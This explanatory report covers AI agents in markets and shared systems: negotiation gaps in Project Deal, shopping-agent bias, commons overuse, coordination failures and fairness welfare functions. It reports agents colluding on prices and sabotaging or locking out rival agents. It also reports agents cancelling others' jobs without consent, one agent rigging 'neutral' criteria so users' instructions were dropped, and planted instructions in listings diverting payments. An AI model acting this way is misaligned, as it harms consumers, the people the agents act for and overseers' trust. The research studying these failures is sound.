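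Investigators can copy and test a pricing agent, which they can't do with a human executive. A court could order a test that forces a price cut, as Tran and Yu did, to see whether the agent punishes it. Investigators would need a copy of the agent and a realistic simulation of its market, and lawmakers would first have to decide that punishing price cuts is an offence even without an agreement. Lawmakers would also have to decide whom to blame, since in the markets Lee studied, the seller whose agent pushed the price up earned less from the increase than rivals who charged a few cents less.

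## Do people with weaker AI agents get worse deals?

Customers in the pricing experiments could only accept or reject a price. A customer with an AI agent could haggle, but the seller can have an agent too, and one agent may negotiate better than the other.

Suppose the owner of an old bike would accept $30 for it and a buyer would pay up to $80. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the $50 between their limits is the *surplus* they divide. At $65 the seller gets $35 of the surplus, but if the seller's agent settles for $38, the seller gets only $8. The seller still gains from that sale, so a "worse deal" here means a smaller share of the surplus, or no sale at all. Which share is fair depends on the welfare function one applies, but experiments can test whether weaker agents get less.

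### Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), people traded their own belongings through AI agents. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a market much like classified ads for 69 employees at its San Francisco office, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style, and the answers shaped their agent's instructions. The agents then advertised items, haggled and closed deals in the office chat system without consulting anyone.

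The company ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know that the models differed or which copy would count. The one that counted was an all-Opus market, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The participants then met to hand over the goods.

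The table shows Anthropic's estimates of the difference that Opus made compared with Haiku.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | Yes |
| Chance of selling a listed item | +6.6 percentage points | No |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | Yes |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | No |

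The average price was $20.05, so the price gaps are 12 or 13 per cent of the average. Participants in the market that counted averaged between five and six deals each, so a difference of two deals is large. Some price gaps were much larger. For example, one buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller, and $38 for the same bike when Haiku did.

Participants hardly seemed to notice a difference. They rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the results of Opus's trades higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher.

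Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the price gaps. If the two ends of the fairness scale represented the buyer and the seller, a weak agent's bad purchases and bad sales would cancel out in the average. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the ranking to be statistically significant. People may also reasonably care more about which items they got than about a few dollars.

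The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with their colleagues, and one told Claude that it was important to come across as nice. Strangers and businesses would probably bargain harder. The price estimates may also overstate Opus's skill at haggling, because Opus agents may have found better opportunities instead, though that would also benefit the people they represented.

### What makes an agent a weak negotiator?

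In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over real products, from electronics to houses, in simulated sales. Compared with a pair of equally strong agents, weak sellers facing a strong buyer took in 9.5 per cent less on average, and weak buyers facing a strong seller paid about 2 per cent more. A 9.5 per cent drop in revenue can cut a seller's profit by a much larger percentage. If an item costs the seller $80 and sells for $90.50 instead of $100, the profit falls by nearly half.

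Some agents also ignored their instructions. The worst, a small Qwen model, went over its buyer's budget in nearly 12 per cent of cases. Many buyers' agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, and some then paid more than the list price.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models. The buyer knew more than the seller about likely demand. Agents using the lowest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and zero for the top tier. A simple program that checks every contract for a loss before the agent accepts it would prevent most of these mistakes.

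An agent's ability is a less reliable guide to its share of the surplus. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 per cent, slightly more than the 35.2 per cent that the weaker GPT-5-mini got. But the pattern didn't hold across companies. Alibaba's top Qwen model was highly capable, yet it kept only 27 per cent when selling to other companies' top models, while Google's kept 48 per cent.

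An agent's instructions can matter more than its model. Liang and Xu told the agents how much each side would lose by waiting, and these numbers accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in the agents' shares. A principal can tell an agent to be patient even when the deal is urgent. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports a large competition between AI negotiators in which warm agents got better outcomes overall and dominant agents claimed more within the deals they made. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices. The difference may be that an agent can work out when to give way from a cost of waiting, but not from an instruction to "negotiate hard".

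An agent can also fail to use a strong bargaining position. A seller with another buyer waiting can hold out for a better price, but the models in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tended to concede more when they had such an advantage than when they didn't. A good price also doesn't help much if the seller can't deliver. *BazaarBench* (2026), which simulated a resale market, linked 170 completed sales under deadline pressure to a failure by the seller's agent. In 161 of them, the agent had promised the same item to someone else.

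### Taking the first offer

An agent has to find someone to trade with before it can haggle. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents look for restaurants or contractors and businesses' agents answer them. A customer might want two dishes and outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches, asks businesses about prices and amenities, receives offers and pays for one. If anything the customer asked for is missing, the purchase counts as worthless.

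When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. But the agents seldom compared offers properly. Every model chose the first offer at least 60 per cent of the time, and some always did. Even in the least biased case, when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors, it chose the first offer 4.5 times as often as the third.

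Suppose three restaurants offer the same meal at $10, $12 and $14, and their offers arrive in random order. An agent that waits for all three pays $10, while one that takes the first offer pays $12 on average. If the most expensive restaurant then installs faster software and always answers first, the second agent pays $14. Businesses in such a market would gain more by answering faster than by charging less.

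When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. All three models are more than a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

The stronger models were much harder to cheat. Some businesses in the simulation claimed fake awards, invented reviews or planted instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The planted instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the cheating business. Even so, Sonnet 4.5 was among the models that always took the first offer in some tests.

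### How sellers and platforms can exploit shopping agents

A business can take advantage of an agent's habits without lying. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position on the page can strongly affect whether an AI shopper picks it. The effect differed between models and persisted when the researchers changed the agents' instructions. Sellers could also win substantial market share by having an AI system rewrite their product descriptions to suit AI buyers.

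Bansal and colleagues found less position bias. When choosing among three identical businesses, the leading models picked each position about equally often, while one small model picked the third listing 57 to 67 per cent of the time. Position bias may therefore be mostly a problem for people with weaker agents, at least when the list is short.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models what happens if the bias is strong. A shopping agent gives each product a score, and its chance of choosing a product is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. Top placement adds 1.30 to the score, while quality and price together usually change it by only about 0.15. If two products are otherwise equal, the agent picks the top one with probability

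$$\frac{e^{1.30}}{e^{1.30} + 1} \approx 0.79.$$

If the top product is worse by the full 0.15, the agent still picks it 76 per cent of the time.

Suppose a platform lists two equally good products, one at $20 and one at $30, and takes a 10 per cent commission. For simplicity, assume the agent picks the top product 79 per cent of the time whatever it costs. Shoppers pay an average of $22.10 when the cheap product is on top and $27.90 when the expensive one is, so the platform's average commission rises from $2.21 to $2.79 per sale. The platform therefore has a reason to put the expensive product first, and sellers can learn that a higher price gets them a better position. The platform and the sellers don't have to communicate for this to happen, and rivals don't have to refrain from undercutting each other, as they would if sellers were colluding. Because the model assumes a strong bias, it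 shows how exploitation could work rather than how common it is.

A shopper's agent could shuffle the list before choosing. The platform would lose control over the order, but shoppers would still pay $25 on average, because the agent would still choose mostly by position.

### The French competition authority's opinion

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, discusses several of these risks in its *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026). Agents that complete purchases weren't yet available in France, so much of this part of the opinion is forward-looking and relies on what companies told the authority.

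The authority notes that AI assistants show only a few offers, and that users can't check whether the selection serves their interests or the platform's. An agent that automatically reorders a product may miss a cheaper alternative, and if the platform steered the first purchase, each reorder repeats the harm. When a buyer's agent deals with a seller's agent, bias could affect both the offers made and the offer chosen, much as when a platform favours its own products.

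The opinion mentions Project Deal as an experiment, but says that agents currently cannot negotiate or represent a buyer with real autonomy. The authority therefore considers it too early to worry about collusion between such agents. Its assessment of what agents can do may be fair for services on sale in France, but the agents in Project Deal did negotiate and represent buyers with real autonomy.

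The opinion recommends enforcing existing rules before writing new ones, and starting with guidelines if new measures prove necessary. It also calls for regulators to monitor how agents rank and select offers, and for users to be able to compare offers and take their data to another agent. Easier comparison would help people notice a bad deal, but it wouldn't give them a better negotiator. According to the opinion, paid subscriptions come with more powerful models.

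### Unequal results, unequal access and not knowing

People who object to unequal agents may have different complaints. A seller who knowingly chooses a cheap agent and gets $38 for the bike has a worse result, but knew the risk and could have had a better agent. A seller who can't afford the better agent has a complaint about access. A seller who pays for the best agent has a complaint about secrecy if the provider switches to a smaller model at busy times without telling them.

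Project Deal shows unequal results and gives weaker evidence that people don't notice them. It can't show who would have weak agents in ordinary life, because Anthropic assigned the models at random. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) divides access into whether people have agents, how good the agents are and how many each person can run. Someone with 50 agents could contact 50 sellers while a neighbour's only agent is still negotiating with one seller.

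*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies. One is a basic agent service for everyone, which would help with access but wouldn't stop richer people and companies from buying better agents. The other is to let agents deal only with others of similar ability. That would be hard to arrange, since a highly capable model was the weakest seller in Liang and Xu's matches between companies. It could also leave people with cheap agents trading only with each other.

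### Could cheap agents narrow the gap?

Human bargaining is unequal too. Suppose a skilled haggler would sell the bike for $65 and a shy seller would sell it for $40. If both use agents, and the haggler's better agent gets $65 while the shy seller's cheaper one gets $58, the gap shrinks from $25 to $7. But if the cheaper agent gets only $38, the gap grows to $27. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* leaves open whether inequality between agents is worse than existing kinds, and argues that agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users.

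Some evidence supports this optimism. The middle tier of models in Liang and Xu's experiment almost never accepted a loss, so a moderately priced agent may be enough to protect people from the worst mistakes. But when two agents divide a surplus, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the better agent can keep its advantage even as both improve.

Other evidence suggests that people's existing advantages carry over when they use AI. Anthropic cites a 2025 experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people's demographic characteristics, and the way they instructed their agents, affected how well the agents did. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) tested whether AI advice would make job negotiations more equal and found that it reinforced traditional gender roles. People and agents also bargain differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*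 (2025), people made concessions out of fairness, while LLM agents accepted most offers. Such differences could exist even when total gains were similar, so using agents might change who gains without changing the total.

Project Deal can't settle this question because it had no market in which people haggled for themselves. A better test would include merchants as well as private sellers, and would randomly assign people to haggle in person, use the same free agent or use whichever agent they would normally pay for. Researchers would record each person's income and haggling experience and compare shares of the surplus, counting a failed deal as zero. If poorer and less experienced people got closer to everyone else with agents than without them, the optimists would be right, even if the best agents still got better deals. If the gap between rich and poor grew when people chose their own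 agents but not when everyone had the free one, unequal access would be the main problem. To test whether people notice when they get a worse deal, researchers could afterwards show participants what a stronger agent got for the same item and ask whether they still thought their own deal was fair.

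## What goes wrong when many AI agents use the same computers and resources?

Even AI agents that never negotiate or otherwise deal with each other directly can get in each other's way when they share a computing budget, appointment calendar or power line. They can use up a resource faster than it recovers, all choose the same time slot because they reason alike, or undo each other's work because the people or organizations they act for want incompatible things.

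### Using up a shared stock

Suppose five boats fish a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish. After each month's fishing, the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit. If the boats take 50 tonnes between them from the full lake, the other 50 grow back to 100, so each boat can take 10 tonnes every month. If one boat takes 5 tonnes more, there are 10 tonnes less to catch the next month. The five boats share that loss, so the boat that took more gains 5 tonnes and loses only 2. But if every boat takes 15 tonnes, the stock falls to 25 and recovers to only 50, and the boats catch the last of it in the second month. Each boat has then caught 25 tonnes, when it could have caught 120 over a year. This social dilemma is called the tragedy of the commons.

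Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested LLM agents in a simulation of this kind called GovSim. The agents shared a lake, a pasture or a river polluted by factories, and could talk between harvests. Most models of the time exhausted the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Talking helped, and so did a hint, called universalization, that told each agent what would happen if everyone took as much as it was about to take. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that the hint is based on the idea that agents may overuse the resource because they can't predict the long-term consequences.

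But the whole group got the hint. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents that hold back quickly end up with less than those that don't. In the lake, if one boat takes 10 tonnes and the other four take 15 each, the fish still run out in the second month.

Newer models also overuse a scarce shared resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a model each managed a household's electricity for 24 rounds. Each agent had to keep its own power on and could draw on a shared reserve, which renews fastest when half full. The instructions warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity, but the agents couldn't communicate. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per round from the reserve. The table shows how far below half full the reserve was on average.

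| Most the reserve could renew per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

In the scarcest condition, the agents emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. They could have avoided this by switching off some appliances or contributing more of their daytime surplus.

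The researchers calculated that self-interested households with a discount factor of 0.94 or more would have preserved the reserve, while those with a factor of 0.90 would have drained it about as badly as the models did. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The models behaved like impatient households, though they may also have planned badly or misunderstood how the reserve renews. Giving them more time to reason cut Gemini's average shortfall from 45.5 to 10.2 per cent, but didn't significantly change the results for GPT or Grok.

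### Crowding into the same slot

Suppose ten agents each need an hour on a server that is free for ten hours tonight and can handle one job at a time. If they all see the same forecast that 3 a.m. will be quietest, they all choose 3 a.m., and at most one job gets done. If each agent picked an hour at random, it would have a 39 per cent chance of having the server to itself. A rota would give every agent its own hour. The agents fail because they all reach the same answer, and unlike the boats, none of them gains by doing what harms the others.

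Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several cases of agents making the same choices as each other. In one group of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their version of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, although they could talk to each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment.

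The agents in these experiments were copies of Claude models with similar instructions, and Anthropic expects more variety in the real world. But many real agents will share a model, and if they all make the same mistake, they can quickly overload a system. When Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests.

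Acting alike can also harm third parties. In Anthropic's pricing test, three to eight agents bought at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When there was no private channel, the agents read the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this matching collusion too, but it is weaker evidence of collusion than the agreements, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price if they competed hard. The private agreements go further than the tacit collusion in earlier pricing experiments, where agents could only watch each other's prices.

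### Car chargers that follow one price

Electric cars can crowd a power grid in the same way. A smart charger saves its owner money by waiting for the cheapest hour, but the neighbours' chargers use the same prices and wait for the same hour. If 50 cars charge at once at 11 kilowatts each, they draw 550 kilowatts. If each needs 5 kWh a day and they spread the charging evenly over eight hours, they draw only about 31 kilowatts.

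*Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021) used recorded charging sessions to work out what would happen if cars waited for a cheap rate that starts at midnight. On several days of one week, peak demand would have been well above its level with unmanaged charging.

*Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) argues that most studies exaggerate the problem because they assume that charging doesn't affect the price. Hirth simulated 100 German homes on one local grid, half of them with cars that charge and sell back power according to the hourly wholesale price. With prices fixed in advance, the local peak rose by 260 per cent. When charging by cars across the country raised the price, the peak rose by only 5 per cent, because the cheap hours became less cheap and the cars spread out their charging. Both figures are adjusted for the 18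 per cent more electricity that the homes used. Without that adjustment, the 5 per cent increase would be about a quarter.

This remedy does less for a neighbourhood with unusually many electric cars, because the wholesale price reflects national demand. If only a quarter of local grids had this many electric cars, their peaks would rise by about three quarters. The simulation also assumes that electricity retailers correctly predict how the cars will respond, and Hirth says that anecdotal evidence suggests they don't. Of the six field studies in Hirth's review, five found a new peak, four of them under tariffs with preset cheap hours, which can't adjust when many cars charge at once. The 5 per cent therefore describes what responsive prices could achieve better than what drivers' chargers do today.

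### Sharing out the work

Agents with a common goal can still get in each other's way. They do best when one agent's work doesn't depend on another's. Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. With the weaker Opus 4.8, the group found 41.

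The comparison favors the group, which processed about four times as much text as the separate agents and could search anywhere. Anthropic had told the separate agents to look only in each project's core code. About half of the flaws the group found were outside that code, and within it both methods processed a similar amount of text per flaw found. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so using both is better than using either alone.

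Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, where each part has to work with the others. All the games were bad. Agents using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files but rarely got their changes into the finished program, because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. With 80 agents, each of these models completed few of the more than 870 changes it proposed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, but largely by avoiding each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed most of its changes. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

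Other research also finds that results depend on the task. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* reports that, across 180 experiments, teams performed anywhere from 81 per cent better to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. In *CooperBench*, a test based on real software projects, coding agents succeeded 30 per cent less often together than alone. They sent vague or badly timed messages, broke commitments and misjudged what their partners would do.

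### Lost facts and false reports

A group can have all the facts it needs and still decide badly. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three good things about Ann, and each knows a different good thing about Ben. Each agent therefore sees more reasons to choose Ann, although together they know four good things about Ben and only three about Ann.

Anthropic ran 400 such decisions per model. Groups using Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time, while groups using other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, so for most models the discussion did not correct for the misleading evidence that everyone shared. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

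Agents can also be too trusting. In another test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have identified the unreliable scout by comparing them, but nobody had warned it that a scout might lie. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent.

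Telling agents to be more sceptical might help them resist an agent that lies, but it might also make them dismiss the only agent that has new information. Anthropic therefore warns against treating trust as a single quantity to raise or lower. But Mythos 5 did best on the tests of both problems, so a model can get better at one without getting worse at the other.

### One agent each, or one for everyone?

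When agents work for different people, a group also has to decide whose request comes first. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each person had their own agent with teams in which a single coordinator served everybody. The table shows the average results for two Claude models when team members could send messages. The first two rows give the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible. The last row gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs.

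| Shared resource | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 32% | 12% | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for a software release | 93% | 78% | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | 74.2% | 65.3% | 84.3% | 70.5% |

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other people's computing jobs without consent, which Opus 5 never did. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher, so a good group result can hide unfair treatment of those people.

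In group bookings and food orders, the coordinator honoured one person's special request about twice as often as a team did. The request had almost always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often hadn't read it before ordering.

The fixes that worked addressed the specific failure. In the computing teams, adding a leader that ranked jobs by value produced better results than the coordinator with four or eight users, but not with sixteen. Clearer rules about urgent patients raised Opus 5's clinic result from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. For failed group orders, making a leader place the order helped no more than rerunning the same episode, which fulfilled the request 45.5 per cent of the time with Opus 5. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1 per cent.

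### Incompatible instructions

Suppose two agents control the heating in one office, one with instructions to keep it at 19 degrees and the other at 23. If each agent changes the setting back whenever the other changes it, the temperature keeps changing and neither principal is satisfied. Somebody has to change the instructions, because better control of the heating can't satisfy both.

Anthropic tested a version of this with three copies of the same model. Each had to rewrite one program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. The agents soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them and began sabotaging each other's work. Some conflicts ended when one agent locked the others out, some when all but one gave up, and some in a truce.

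With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In many of the successful truces, the agents apologised, undid what they had done to each other and asked a human to step in.

That 98 per cent describes how the episodes ended, and some were hostile before that. Both Mythos models sometimes locked the other agents out before reversing it, which could do real damage on a working system. A truce may also leave users without what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers dropped their users' instructions. The agent that expected to win had looked for criteria that seemed neutral but favoured its own language. It would have been better to ask the users, who might have cared about something other than speed.

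### Do more capable agents coordinate better?

The best evidence that many agents can work together comes from tasks with a shared goal. In September 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). In November, Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) described how 1,000 agents using a newer model and a shared database reproduced the proof, which took 30 hours according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The speed-up isn't a clean measure of better coordination, because the number of agents changed along with the model, but a thousand agents clearly can work together. Proofs suit them unusually well because a computer checks every step, so the agents don't have to trust each other's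 work.

Mythos 5's results on truces, hidden facts and lying scouts fit the same pattern. But the table of teams and coordinators shows why a better model may not close the gap between them. Opus 5 teams did better than Sonnet 5 teams on all three resources, yet they fell further behind their own coordinator on the computing budget and the clinic calendar, where greater ability helped the coordinator more than the team. The gap narrowed only on the release queue, from 15 to 11 percentage points.

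Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, found that larger models were worse at avoiding overloading a shared resource. Groups of three or four agents repeatedly chose whether to use a resource with room for one or two. Larger models overloaded it in 72.5 per cent of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8 per cent. With three agents and room for one, agents that each chose at random to use the resource a third of the time would overload it in only 26 per cent of rounds.

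That random rule is a demanding standard because the game doesn't reward agents for following it. An agent scores by going when there is room and staying away when there is an overload. With three agents and room for one, in the equilibrium where all choose at random, each goes half the time, and the resource is overloaded in half of all rounds. The smaller models' result may therefore come more from the payoffs than from poor reasoning. The larger models' result is harder to explain this way, but the models are now old and the comparison didn't hold everything else equal.

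Greater ability seems to help most when agents have to understand each other, as in a truce or a discussion. It helps less when they have a reason to take too much or when they all respond to the same signal. For example, a car charger that is better at finding the cheapest hour makes peak demand worse if hourly prices stay fixed. Prices have to respond to demand to spread out the charging.

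## What is a fair outcome, and how much performance does it cost?

When agents that shared a computing budget cancelled other people's jobs, the group's total score was usually higher. The total doesn't show who lost, so judging fairness requires another way to rank outcomes.

Suppose three agents share a server overnight, and only three schedules are possible. The agents finish 12, 9 and 1 jobs under the first schedule, 9, 6 and 3 under the second, and 5, 5 and 4 under the third. All three schedules are Pareto-optimal, because switching from any one to another leaves at least one agent with fewer finished jobs.

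### Four welfare functions

A welfare function combines the agents' payoffs $u_1, u_2, u_3$ into one number. The table shows the results of four common welfare functions, with the highest in bold.

| Rule | Formula | 12, 9, 1 | 9, 6, 3 | 5, 5, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$ | **22** | 18 | 14 |
| Product | $u_1 \times u_2 \times u_3$ | 108 | **162** | 100 |
| Minimum | lowest payoff | 1 | 3 | **4** |
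| Generalised Gini | 0.7 × lowest + 0.2 × middle + 0.1 × highest | 3.7 | 4.2 | **4.3** |

The sum does not reflect how the agents divide the jobs. The minimum depends only on the worst-off agent, so it ranks 5, 5 and 4 above 100, 100 and 3.

The product, also known as Nash welfare or proportional fairness, changes according to each agent's percentage gain or loss. Moving from the first schedule to the second triples the third agent's jobs and cuts the others' by a quarter and a third, so the product rises by half ($3 \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 1.5$). Engineers use this rule to share out bandwidth and time traffic signals, according to *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020).

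The sum, product and minimum all belong to one family, called *alpha-fair* welfare functions:

$$W_\alpha(u) = \sum_i \frac{u_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \neq 1), \qquad W_1(u) = \sum_i \log u_i.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the sum. Setting it to 1 ranks outcomes in the same order as the product, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the ranking approaches that of the minimum. In the server example, the first schedule ranks highest until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.7, the second from there to about 2.7, and the third above that.

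The number $\alpha$ determines how much a better-off agent can lose to help a worse-off one. If their payoffs are $u_j$ and $u_i$ respectively, a small gain for the worse-off agent justifies a loss up to $(u_j/u_i)^\alpha$ times as large for the other. With payoffs of 9 and 3 jobs, the loss can be as large as the gain under the sum ($\alpha = 0$), three times as large under the product ($\alpha = 1$), and nine times as large when $\alpha$ is 2.

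The *generalised Gini* function sorts the payoffs from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight:

$$W(u) = w_1 u_{(1)} + w_2 u_{(2)} + \dots + w_n u_{(n)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n > 0.$$

Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, choose it because it has three properties. It gives a higher score to an outcome that is better for everyone (efficiency). The score also rises when a better-off agent gives something to a worse-off one, as long as the giver doesn't end up behind the recipient (equity). And the score stays the same when two agents swap payoffs (impartiality). But these properties don't determine the weights. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first schedule in the server example would score highest, with 5.6 against 5.1 and 4.5 for the others.

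Some rules use a threshold to combine the sum and the minimum. One such rule in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) subtracts a fixed amount $\Delta$ from every payoff, raises any result below the lowest original payoff to that payoff, and adds up the results. With $\Delta = 4$ the schedules score 14, 11 and 12, so the first wins. With $\Delta = 6$ they score 10, 9 and 12, so the third wins. The second schedule does not win at any threshold, so two rules that compromise between the sum and the minimum can lead to different outcomes.

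### Can we compare one agent's payoff with another's?

Suppose the third agent's owner splits every job into ten smaller ones. The same three schedules then produce (12, 9, 10), (9, 6, 30) and (5, 5, 40). The work hasn't changed, but the third schedule now has the largest sum and the first has the largest minimum, the reverse of before. The second schedule still has the largest product, because all three products are ten times as large.

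Whether such rescaling is a mistake depends on what the numbers mean. Cao, Ding and Granot (2023) distinguish two cases in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*. If the numbers only express each agent's own preferences, their scale is arbitrary, and we can set everyone's best possible payoff to 1. If they measure money, minutes of delay or years of healthy life, they are already comparable, and rescaling would discard information. Even when the numbers are comparable, we still have to decide what is fair. For example, giving donated kidneys to the patients who would gain the most healthy years maximises the total but disadvantages groups of patients who would gain fewer.

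The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule avoids the problem of units by measuring each agent's payoff as a share of the best payoff that agent could get. In the server example, the best payoffs are 12, 9 and 4. The second schedule has the highest minimum share. It gives the agents 75, 67 and 75 per cent of their best payoffs, whereas the third agent gets only 25 per cent under the first schedule and the first agent gets only 42 per cent under the third.

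The product rule depends on the starting point, though not on the units. The mathematician John Nash, who proposed it in 1950 as a solution to bargaining, multiplied each side's gains over having no deal. Suppose the first two agents could finish 5 and 3 jobs on their own machines, and the third could finish none. The products of the gains are then 42, 36 and 0, so the rule selects the first schedule, and the agent with no alternative gets one job. That may realistically predict how the three would bargain, but it's a poor argument that the result is fair.

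### Turns, need, desert and consent

The welfare functions above rank the results of a single night. If the agents can swap places from night to night, they can use the first schedule every time and take turns finishing 12, 9 and 1 jobs. Each agent then averages 7.3 jobs a night, more than any agent finishes under the third schedule, and the nightly total stays at 22.

Taking turns also evens out the drivers' payoffs in the merge game. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) gives a similar two-player example. Siddique and colleagues show more generally that an agent can act more fairly if its policy takes into account what each party has received so far.

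Taking turns doesn't help if the same agent is always the hard one to serve, or if a bad night can't be made up later. An agent with a deadline tomorrow gains nothing from 12 finished jobs next week. The four functions reflect urgency only if the designer builds it into the payoffs, for example by counting an urgent job as five ordinary ones.

Whether the minimum rule can reflect what people deserve also depends on what it is applied to. According to *Uber Stable* (2024), Sühr and colleagues propose that a ride-hailing platform should make drivers' incomes proportional, over time, to the hours they are active. A driver who works ten hours should then earn five times as much as one who works two. Applying the minimum rule to income per hour could achieve this, but applying it to daily income would treat the part-time driver as the one who needs help.

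Consent is harder to build in, because it concerns how people reached an outcome. The second schedule gets the same score whether the server's operator imposes it or the three owners agree to it. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, suggest a partial answer for air traffic control. The US aviation regulator could agree on a value of $\alpha$ with the airlines, then apply it whenever bad weather reduces the number of landing slots. The airlines would agree to the rule before they knew which of them the next storm would hurt, although a large airline could still guess which rule usually suits it.

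### Fairness between groups

Impartiality is reasonable for three interchangeable agents, but it can hide differences between groups. If human-driven cars always get the lowest payoffs and self-driving cars the highest, an impartial function gives the same score as it would if the low payoffs were spread across both kinds.

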